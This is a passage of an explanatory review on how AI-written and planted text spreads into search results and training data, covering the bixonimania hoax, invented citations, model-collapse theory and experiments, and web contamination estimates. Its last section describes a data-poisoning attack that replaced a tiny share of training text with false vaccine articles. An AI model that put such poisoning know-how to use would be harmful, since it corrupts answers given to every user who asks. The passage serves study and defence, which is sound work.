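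Some of the answers may not have needed either route. Smithsonian magazine notes that some were replies to questions that named bixonimania, and a model can answer as if an unfamiliar term were real without having seen it anywhere. Questions that described darkened eyelids and blue light without naming the condition provide stronger evidence. A chatbot that answered one of these with the name almost certainly got it from the planted pages.

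The answers in 2025 are harder to explain. By then developers had released models with later knowledge cutoffs, which might have learned about the condition during training, but models could also have found the pages through search. Repeating the experiment now would not show which happened, because news coverage has exposed the hoax and the condition has a Wikipedia page. A model with web search would probably find a correction, and a model that identified the hoax without search might have learned about it from the coverage.

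The hoax also had an advantage that most AI fabrications lack. Before 2024 nobody had written about bixonimania, so a search for the word could find only the planted material and anything that repeated it. A false claim about diabetes would compete with a huge number of accurate pages.

### What happens when real pages compete

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* tested that kind of competition. The researchers took 1,000 questions from a standard set and used Google to collect ten real web pages for each. They then added one AI-written page per question in each of 20 rounds, until two-thirds of the pages were AI-written. In each round, a ranking system chose the ten most relevant pages and a model wrote an answer from them.

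The experiment used two kinds of AI-written page. For the first, a model combined material from the real pages, to imitate websites that produce articles to attract search traffic. For the second, the model wrote articles without using the real pages and then replaced facts with plausible false ones, to imitate deliberate misinformation. The experiment also compared two ranking systems: BM25, a widely used formula based largely on matching words, and a language model that judged relevance.

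These were the results after the last round:

| AI-written pages | Ranking system | AI-written share of top ten results | AI-written share of pages cited in answers | Correct answers at start | Correct answers at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined from real pages | BM25 | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Combined from real pages | Language model | 80.0% | 81.7% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Deliberately misleading | BM25 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
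| Deliberately misleading | Language model | 0.1% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The AI-written pages that combined real material took over the search results, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before. The researchers call this state "deceptively healthy" because the answers look fine while nearly all their sources are AI-written. However, the AI-written pages were more accurate than the real ones, with an automated judge finding the right answer in 66.8% of them and 51.7% of the real pages. The experiment shows that AI-written pages can displace human ones, but not that fabrications in them would spread unnoticed.

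The misleading pages are closer to a published fabrication. The language-model ranking excluded almost all of them. BM25 included more, but the model that wrote the answers rarely cited them.

The evidence that the misleading pages made answers less accurate is weak. The researchers conclude that they did, especially with BM25, where accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. But with the language-model ranking, accuracy varied by 2.4 points (from 66.6% to 69.0%) from the fifth round on, even though misleading pages never made up more than 0.1% of the results. Ordinary variation could therefore explain most of the drop with BM25.

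The experiment's design could also have made the systems look more resistant than they are. It always included ten real pages per question, whereas the datafication article and bixonimania had few or no accurate pages to compete with. The misleading pages came from GPT-5 nano, a small model, and nobody tailored them to fool a particular ranking system. But the experiment left out signals that real search engines use, such as a site's reputation, and these could exclude more misleading pages.

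### Whether an attached citation sways a model

A page that reaches a model may also contain a citation that makes a claim look better supported than it is. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how citations affect a model's judgement of a claim. They took 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine and attached either a real or an invented citation, which produced 220,564 prompts. Each citation gave an author, a publication and a year. The researchers also tested every claim without a citation.

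Three small models answered the full set of prompts, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct label for each claim and judged whether each answer was a hallucination. For true claims, a hallucination was mainly a denial of the fact, and for false claims it was agreement with the error.

| Model | Change in hallucination rate when a true claim had an invented citation | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
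|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fewer hallucinations |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fewer hallucinations |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | More hallucinations |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | More hallucinations |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | More hallucinations |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | No clear change |

Invented citations made every model worse at judging true claims, but they made three models better at rejecting false ones. The hallucination rate on false claims fell by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 13.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose for three other models, by at most 4.6 points.

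For at least three models, general suspicion seems to explain the errors on true claims better than the failure of reasoning "under authority pressure" that Khurana and colleagues describe. The models that became more sceptical of false claims also denied the most additional true claims, as they would if an unfamiliar citation made them doubt whatever accompanied it. If models were deferring to authority, a citation should have made them more willing to accept a true claim. The prestige of the publication also made little difference, at most 3.7 points between the four levels, with no steady trend in any model.

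Real citations also increased hallucinations on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points, so the suspicion was not specific to invented sources. The general-knowledge claims had no academic sources of their own, so the researchers gave them real citations from other fields, some of which fit poorly. The automated judge could not look up sources either, so it may have penalised some answers that reasonably questioned a citation.

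The prompts tested whether models accept a claim, not whether they would repeat its fake reference. Rejecting a claim because of a strange citation would probably help stop a fabrication if the claim is false, but it creates a new error if the claim is true. The seven models did not include the largest available, and susceptibility had no simple relationship to size, so the results are a poor guide to how the largest models would respond.

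### How often repetition has been shown

None of these studies estimates what share of published fabrications later authors repeat. The audits of research papers can't provide that estimate either. The largest, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, treats works with several citations in Google Scholar as real, so it leaves out the fabricated works that are cited most often.

Direct evidence of repetition is limited to a few cases. The Elsevier example appeared in hundreds of papers, largely through a template. In Georgia, a judge adopted two invented cases from a lawyer's draft. ChatGPT described the datafication article as real, based on a page that cited it, and bixonimania appeared in both chatbot answers and a medical journal. But people invented the Elsevier example and bixonimania, and a model was probably involved in the other two cases, though this is unproven. The individual steps are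 therefore much better documented than the full sequence, in which a model invents something, a person publishes it and someone else demonstrably copies it.

The known cases may also be unusual. Williamson found his phantom because an author happened to submit it to a journal he edits. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, learned that a paper had cited a non-existent work of hers only because the journal's editor wrote to all six scholars the paper had falsely cited. She told Retraction Watch, for *Above and beyond* (2026), that she suspects most such citations are never discovered. If she is right, repetition is more common than it appears. But a phantom with dozens of citations is much easier to find than a fabricated reference that appears once, so the well-known cases could exaggerate how typical repetition is.

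There is even less evidence for claims that fabrications feed back into AI training. Brzozowski told Maiberg that invented names were already feeding back into models trained on web text, and that this could make it harder to tell which model had produced them. This is plausible, but finding the names online doesn't show that a model learned them there. Tay doubts that individual phantom references appear often enough in training data to have much effect.

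Researchers could measure how often papers repeat each other's fabricated references by grouping papers that contain the same non-existent reference and ordering each group by independently recorded dates. They could then check whether the later papers cite the earlier ones or share unusual errors with them. Asking models for references on the same subjects, with web search off, would show how many of the matches could have arisen without copying.

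## Theory and simulation of models trained on other models' text

AI-written text could harm later models even if no single fabrication spreads. Researchers have studied this mainly through mathematics and small simulations of model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose quality or variety.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as error on real test data rising at all, rising catastrophically or growing without limit. Four concern the model's output, in which variety shrinks towards nothing, rare content disappears, distinct kinds of content blur together, or content appears that is unlike anything in the original data. Under the last definition, a model has collapsed if extra training data helps it less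 than it should.

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Its researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team counted it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

### Fitting a bell curve to its own output

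The simplest example of collapse uses numbers instead of text. We take *n* numbers from a bell curve, such as people's heights, and calculate their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. We then draw *n* new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, throw the old numbers away, and repeat. The fitted curve represents the model, and the new numbers represent its output.

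The variance tends to shrink because a sample's own mean sits in the middle of that sample, so the numbers lie closer to it than to the true mean. If the calculation divides by *n*, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the result is on average (1 − 1/*n*) times the true variance. Every round applies the same factor again, so the expected variance after *t* rounds is

(1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × the original variance.

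With 100 numbers per round, about 61% of the variance is left after 50 rounds. With 10,000 numbers, 99.5% is left.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead removes the shrinkage on average but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. The average variance doesn't shrink because a few runs with very large variances offset the many in which it does. With this formula and 100 numbers per round, the median run keeps about 60% of its variance after 50 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging single runs, since nobody can afford to train a long series of language models many times and average the results. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that bell-curve fitting collapses with probability 1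 unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays in use.

The fitted curve also drifts sideways because each sample's mean is slightly off. With the corrected formula, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes entirely from the drifting mean, not from the loss of variety. With the uncorrected formula, the shrinking variance slows the drift, and the expected error stays bounded. The process therefore counts as collapse under the "error grows without limit" definition if the calculation divides by *n* − 1, but not if it divides by *n*.

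### Why rare content disappears first

A similar process removes rare statements from text. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements, and a model learns exactly how common each one is and generates 1,000 new ones. The chance that the new corpus lacks a statement that appeared ten times is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For a statement that appeared once, the chance is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, missing statements never return, and more drop out until only one remains.

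Reaching that end state could take a very long time. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the size of the corpus times its entropy, a measure of its variety. For a corpus as large as the web, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But rare statements can disappear much sooner. A statement that appears only once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, whether the corpus holds a thousand statements or a trillion.

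Real language models generalise rather than copy frequencies exactly, so they can produce sentences that aren't in their training corpus and may fail to learn some that are. Shumailov and colleagues therefore distinguish three sources of error: the sample is finite, the model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may miss the best fit.

### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues published their study in Nature in July 2024, and it became the standard reference for model collapse. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a corpus as large as the original, which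 they trained the next model on. They repeated this process over several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

The models' predictions became clearly worse over the generations when later models trained on none of the original articles, but only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. For example, when given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

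The experiment shows that a small model can degrade this way, but not that the degradation continues indefinitely. Schaeffer and colleagues say that in an earlier version of the study, perplexity rose, fell slightly and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. The experiment also used beam search to generate text, which looks for highly probable continuations and may have reduced variety faster than ordinary sampling would.

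The accompanying mathematical framework allows each corpus to mix original data, the previous corpus and the newest model's output, but the proofs assume that each corpus contains only the newest model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) confirmed this condition in *Author Correction*, which fixed a misprint in it.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Older text stays on the web when developers train new models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two cases, one in which each round's new data replaces the old data and one in which it is added to the old data. They calculated the difference exactly for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs.

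The first model learns its weights from real data. It then generates new outcomes for the same inputs, including fresh random noise, and the next model learns from those. If the new data replaces the old, the expected squared error after *k* rounds is *k* times its first value. If the data accumulates, the error is the first value multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*².

When each round's data replaces the previous data, each model keeps all the noise from earlier rounds and adds the same amount again. When data accumulates instead, the data from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the weights only 1/*i* as far and adds only 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The sum of these fractions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

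The researchers also considered an intermediate case, in which the dataset grows as fast as under accumulation but consists entirely of the newest model's output. The error then grows slowly, but without limit:

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic dataset | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

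*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result for accumulated data beyond linear regression.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Replacing the data increased the test error in every setup, while accumulating data left it equal or lower. The "real" data was TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test compared one model's text with another's. In image generators trained on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generators seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. A limit on average error therefore doesn't guarantee that rare content survives.

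Accumulating model-generated data is also worse than adding real data. After ten rounds, the linear model has ten times its original data. That much real data would have cut its error to roughly a tenth of the starting level, but the accumulated data raises it by 55%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

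### When a small share of synthetic text matters

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They too studied linear regression, but they asked how the error changes as the training set grows, not as the rounds go by. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error in a simple version of their model is approximately

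σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of inputs, σ² the amount of noise, *p* the synthetic share of the data, and *c*² the size of the mismatch between synthetic and real data. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. At a synthetic share of 1%, the error can't fall below 0.0001*c*².

That minimum matters only once the rest of the error is very small. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples per input, or at 100 if the synthetic share is 10%. "Collapse" here means the model stops improving, not that it gets worse from one generation to the next, so this result is compatible with the π²/6 limit.

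Dohmatob and colleagues assume Gaussian (bell-curve) data and either a linear model or a simplified neural network in which training adjusts only the final layer. Their most important assumption is that the mismatch *c*² stays the same however much data there is. In the simulations by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, however, the mismatch comes from sampling noise, so it would shrink if each round had more data.

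Dohmatob and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on simple stories. As the training data grew, the model improved more slowly if even a moderate amount of it was synthetic. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but this experiment did not establish a firm limit. The larger study *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on synthetic data does not necessarily make a model worse, which limits how far these results can be extrapolated.

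### What fresh human text changes

*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) adds new human writing in every round of training, which neither the accumulation model nor the Nature experiment does. It uses a simple language model that estimates the probability of each possible next word. In each round, a share α of the training data is new human text and the rest comes from the latest model. The new model trains on the whole mixture, with the two sources unlabeled.

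If the amount of data per round stays constant and large, the error settles at about

1 / (1 − (1 − α)²)

times the first model's error. Dohmatob and colleagues derived the same factor for linear regression when developers mix real data with the latest model's output in every round.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, ran a comparable experiment with GPT-2 and Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on 2,000 samples, with a fixed share of fresh human text, for seven rounds after the first model:

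| Fresh human text in each round | Final error in theory, relative to the first model | Perplexity after seven rounds in Wang's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 33.5 |
| 75% | 1.07 | 34.4 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 35.9 |
| 25% | 2.29 | 38.6 |
| 0% | Equal to the number of samples | 126.9 |

The two columns measure different things, so only their patterns can be compared. In both, most of the damage occurs when no human text remains. Wang's experiment used a small model and few samples, and perplexity was still rising slowly at each intermediate share of human text.

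Bakshi and Chakraborty also proved that the error can fall to zero if the amount of data keeps growing and the human share stays above some fixed level. This holds even if the human share shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough and the data grows fast enough. The result is consistent with the minimum error in *Strong Model Collapse* because the synthetic data differs. Bakshi and Chakraborty take it from the latest model, which improves as the data grows, so its mismatch with human text disappears. They also found that without fresh human text, accumulating data cannot produce a better model than the first one, because the old text and the synthetic text derived from it contain no new information about human writing.

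### Many models sharing one corpus

Models trained on web text learn from one another's output as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Human text is a stable source because no arrows point to it. A model that has stopped training also counts as a stable source.

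In this network, a group of models collapses if no stable source reaches it, and so does any model that learns from that group, directly or indirectly. Suppose three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on human text plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if the fourth gets 90% of its data from people. But a model that trains entirely on synthetic text doesn't collapse if that text comes from a model with a steady supply of human data.

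The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical estimators, not language models specifically. They describe the limit after infinitely many rounds, assuming that each source supplies at least a fixed share of the data and that the amount of data per round grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Collapse here means that the error becomes infinitely larger than the error from the same amount of real data. No developer will reach that limit, and the proofs don't establish how much damage ten rounds would do.

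Wang treats contamination as an epidemic in two populations, text collections and AI models. "Infected" models add synthetic text to collections, and infected collections pass it to new models. Both can recover through filtering or retraining. The contamination persists if the reproduction number, which measures how strongly it spreads, is above 1. Wang calculates a value of 2.62 in the main scenario and a range of 1.10 to 6.63.

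These numbers illustrate the model and do not measure the web. For example, the filtering rate is a detector accuracy of about 85% multiplied by the estimated 12% of platforms that use detectors. Infection means only that the synthetic share has passed some threshold at which quality suffers, and Wang doesn't measure that threshold.

Wang's GPT-2 experiments provide better evidence about learning from several models. With no human text in the training data, perplexity rose by 85.6 points when the text came from five models and by 87.6 points when it came from one, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When half the data was human, the number of source models made no detectable difference. The share of synthetic text affected perplexity far more than the number of models that produced it.

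### Which assumptions fit the web

Complete replacement is the least realistic assumption. Old human text remains online, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading developers have copies from before AI text was common. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that recovery from collapse is "nearly impossible", which is reasonable for a closed loop that has lost its original data. But a developer who still has the older corpus can train a new model on it.

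Accumulation is closer to reality, but it leaves out new human writing, which makes it too pessimistic, and it assumes that every model trains on all the available text, which makes it too optimistic. If developers select a limited sample from a growing pool of text, the human share of that sample may fall. Schaeffer and colleagues report that test error seems to stabilise in simulations of this case, but they knew of no proof. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses another simple model of language to show that training on a mix of real and synthetic text stays close to the original distribution only if the amount of synthetic text is limited.

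The lasting mismatch in *Strong Model Collapse* also has some support. The rise of words such as "delve" in astronomy papers suggests that models have kept a recognisable style over several years, and a larger corpus wouldn't remove it. But much of this text is hard to fit into any of the theories, because the theories classify each piece of training data as produced by either a person or a model. When an astronomer has a model polish a paper about a new observation, the style is partly synthetic and the information is new.

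People also choose what to publish, which models of unfiltered output leave out. A writer who deletes a passage about jackrabbits from an article on church towers removes the kind of error that accumulates in the Nature experiment. Bakshi and Chakraborty suggest that such selection could keep weak models from contributing much text. But selection could also reduce variety if people prefer conventional prose.

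Developers' filters help to the extent that they can tell human from synthetic text. Suppose half of a corpus is human, and a filter wrongly discards 10% of the human text and lets through 20% of the synthetic text. The human share rises from 50% to 82%, but the filter removes 45% of the corpus. As models' writing gets closer to human writing, even an ideal filter works less well, but in these theories synthetic text that is statistically very close to human text does little damage.

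A catastrophic loss of quality looks unlikely because human text persists and grows, people and developers filter text, and there have been only a few generations of models since 2022. A lasting shift in style and some loss of rare content are plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues reach a similar forecast by giving more weight to studies with realistic assumptions. That weighting is their own judgement, and Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, but results from studies that include fresh human text also support this forecast.

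### Particular false claims

All of these results concern contamination of the overall distribution of training text, not specific false statements. They don't predict, for example, whether a later model will learn the fictional consultant's fabricated reference, "Sleep Debt on Rotating Wards" by Hartley and Osei.

In the simplest model of text, a statement's truth does not affect its chance of surviving. A statement that accounts for 1 in every 1,000 statements in the corpus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the only one left. Its expected share of the corpus stays the same from round to round, but it will most likely disappear. This kind of collapse would tend to remove an isolated fabrication along with equally rare facts, and would be more likely to preserve a popular misconception.

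The other theories measure average error, which a single claim barely affects. The mismatch *c*² doesn't distinguish an unusual style from a false statement. In the definition of collapse that mentions "hallucinated" data, the word means output unlike the original data. That could exclude a made-up reference to a nursing study, which looks very much like a real one.

Whether a model learns a false claim probably depends on details these theories leave out, such as how many pages repeat the claim, how they word it and whether other pages contradict it.

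## Evidence from trained models on whether contamination does damage

Researchers can test some of these details by comparing models trained on text with a known amount of contamination to models trained on uncontaminated text. Developers of commercial models take much of their training text from the web, so how far the results apply to those models depends partly on how much AI-written text the web contains.

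### How much of the web is AI-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate of how common AI-generated text is on the web, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web that many developers use to train models. The snapshots ran from January 2019 to August 2026. In the last one, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022 and has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

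AI-text detectors miss some AI writing and flag some human writing, so the share of pages they flag is a poor estimate of the share that is AI-written. The algebra behind the estimate for biomedical papers can correct for these errors, with flagged pages in place of papers that contain a telltale word. If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 70% of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues built a statistical model that makes this kind of correction separately for different kinds of page. They used mainly pages archived before 2022, when almost nothing online was AI-written, to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and text of known origin to measure how often they catch AI writing.

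The correction is least certain outside English. The main detector caught only 36% of the AI-written text in a multilingual test set, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages no test set covered.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Most-linked domains | 11.6% |
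| Least-linked domains | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

About four-fifths of the growth came from the two least-linked groups of sites, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. A developer who favours well-linked sites, universities and government pages would therefore collect much less AI-written text than one who takes pages at random.

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. That is much lower than the figure from Visokay and colleagues, though the Pew researchers used the same detector on the same archive, a month earlier.

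Part of the gap arises because Pew reported the share of pages its detector flagged, without correcting for AI-written pages it missed. Pew also seems to have set a stricter threshold, since it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study. But if Pew's detector caught 72% of AI-written pages, roughly what Visokay and colleagues measured for English, correcting for the misses would raise Pew's 10% to about 13%. The detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI-written pages for the corrected share to reach 32.8%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which may explain some of the rest. The AI-written share of English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three.

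Estimates for new pages are higher, because much of the web predates ChatGPT. For pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center's estimate was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that these dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

The most quoted figure, that 74% of new pages contain AI-generated content, comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs ran its own detector on 900,000 new English-language pages in April 2025 and counted every page where it found any AI text. It classed about 72% of the pages as a mixture of human and AI writing and only 2.5% as entirely AI-written. The 74% is therefore closer to an estimate of how many writers use AI at all than of how much new text a model wrote.

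Like the estimates for research papers, these figures don't show how much of the text is false. They also differ from the AI-written share of a training corpus, because developers filter web pages, use some sources more than others, and add books, code and older snapshots of the web.

### When synthetic text helps and when it hurts

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* is the largest of the training experiments. Feiyang Kang's team trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, each with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. They compared ordinary web text from Common Crawl with two kinds of synthetic text. For the first kind, a model rewrote real web pages, either in clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

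The researchers then measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen, mostly from standard collections such as Wikipedia articles:

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No better |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | As good after 5 to 10 times less training, at large scale |
| Textbook chapters only | Clearly worse |
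| Two-thirds textbook chapters, one-third web text | Worse |
| One-third textbook chapters, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rewritten pages was around 30%. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5% in small models and rose with scale. Pages rewritten by a stronger model, with 70 billion parameters, were no more useful for training than those from a model with 8 billion, and were sometimes less useful.

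These results contradict the strictest reading of *Strong Model Collapse*, in which even 1% of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size, the mixtures ended up better than web text alone, but that is a long extrapolation from models of at most 3 billion parameters. The mixtures may have done better because the comparison text was unfiltered. Rewriting a messy web page removes much of the clutter and keeps most of the information, which may make it better training material.

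AI-written text on the web includes something like both kinds. A paper that a model polished for its author resembles the rewritten pages, and an article that a marketing site generated from a keyword resembles the textbook chapters. The second kind is more likely to contain fabrications, because the model has no source text to follow. If these comparisons hold, the damage depends heavily on the proportion of each kind, but neither Pew's study nor that of Visokay and colleagues measured the two separately.

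The experiment also covers only one round of training, so it can't show what happens when later models learn from these models' output. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text, not whether the model has learned accurate facts. A model could predict slightly better and still have learned a wrong date from a textbook chapter.

### Medical reports in a closed loop

The most alarming results come from medicine. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied models that learn to write medical reports from other models' reports. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports and had it write the same number of new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on only the synthetic reports, and repeated the process until they had five generations.

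The reports' vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the researchers' sample of last-generation reports, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. Each generation started with a fresh copy of the model, so the damage must have come from the text rather than from training a single model repeatedly.

In a second experiment, the models were also given real X-rays while they trained on synthetic reports. The share of reports that declared "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality still rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The models continued to report nonexistent abnormalities at a rate of about 20%, so the additional harm came from omitted findings rather than invented ones. This fits the theory that rare content disappears first.

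Some of the paper's results for individual conditions are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the last generation reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images, which would have caught nearly every real case. The overall loss of variety is much better supported than the figures for collapsed lungs.

The form of the damage also depended on the model. When the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a newer and much larger model, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled. Many of the new words had nothing to do with medicine, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. Someone checking only for shrinking vocabulary would have judged these records improved.

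Two doctors edited 100 hospital discharge summaries from successive generations of models until they were fit to use. They had to rewrite 57% of the content from the model trained on real summaries, 65% from the next model and about 88% from the two after that. In this test, the summaries were therefore already poor before any contamination, and contamination made them nearly useless.

Ordinary training differs from this design in almost every respect. From the second generation on, the models in the main experiments saw no human reports at all. Each learned from a single predecessor, in one narrow genre, and nobody corrected the synthetic reports before the next model learned from them. The researchers also tested mixtures, with 5,000 reports per generation. These are the perplexities on real reports after the last generation, compared with about 5.4 for the first model:

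| Real reports in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

As in Wang's experiment with Wikipedia text, most of the increase occurred only when no human text remained. Increasing the number of synthetic reports to 25,000 without adding real ones worsened perplexity to 346.6. But perplexity is an average, and it hides a loss of variety that matters in medicine. With 25% real reports, the last model's reports still contained only 43 different words. He and colleagues suggest that training sets may need to be at least 50% to 75% real to preserve rare findings, although they expect the threshold to vary.

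A hospital could come closer to these conditions than a developer training on the whole web. If its doctors approve AI-drafted reports with little editing and it then trains a specialised model on its recent records, it has few independent sources that could supply what the drafts left out.

### What filtering achieves

He and colleagues also filtered the training reports, keeping the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and giving priority to the most unusual real reports so that rare conditions would survive. With 25% real reports, filtering raised the last model's vocabulary from 43 words to 93 but barely changed perplexity. Doubling the share of real reports lowered perplexity far more than filtering did.

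This filter requires someone to know which reports are real. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, studied the harder case in which nobody has labelled the text. They trained a detector to estimate how likely each text was to be AI-written, then sampled training text at random, favouring texts likely to be human. In experiments with models of 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this prevented collapse, and it improved performance when the corpus contained enough human text. Unlike deleting doubtful texts, giving them less weight leaves some chance of using a human text that the detector misjudges.

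Another approach is to test a whole corpus before training on it. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) score text on three features: how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly its rare phrases thin out, and how much its predictability varies across several small language models. They compare the scores with those of text from before AI writing was common. A developer can then delete the sections that differ most.

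The researchers tested whether filtering out contamination restores what a model learns, but only on a very small scale. They mixed eight statements about fictional entities into a corpus that was 70% contaminated, trained a small model on it and asked for the statements back. Before any filtering, the model recalled all eight with one kind of contamination and seven with the other. Contamination had done no harm, so filtering had nothing to repair. When the researchers deleted 75% of the corpus, more than the contaminated 70%, they began to remove the statements too, and recall fell to six and five respectively. The result shows that filtering too much reduces recall, but it can't show whether filtering recovers lost accuracy.

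Computing time is another obstacle. The full method took at least 155 days per billion tokens on a single processor core. Graphics processors, which Myakala and colleagues did not have, would be much faster, but a modern training corpus contains trillions of tokens.

All these filters aim at distributional contamination, so they could keep a human-written article that repeats a fabricated reference.

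### Planted medical falsehoods

A small amount of factual contamination can have a measurable effect if it is concentrated on one subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. They then compared the answers of models trained on the altered and original versions. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to spread medical errors.

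Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that, for that dose, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, and that harmful content increased by 4.8%. The articles averaged about 500 tokens, roughly a page of text. The increase in harmful content was modest, but the attack affected every user who asked about vaccines and would cost very little to repeat.

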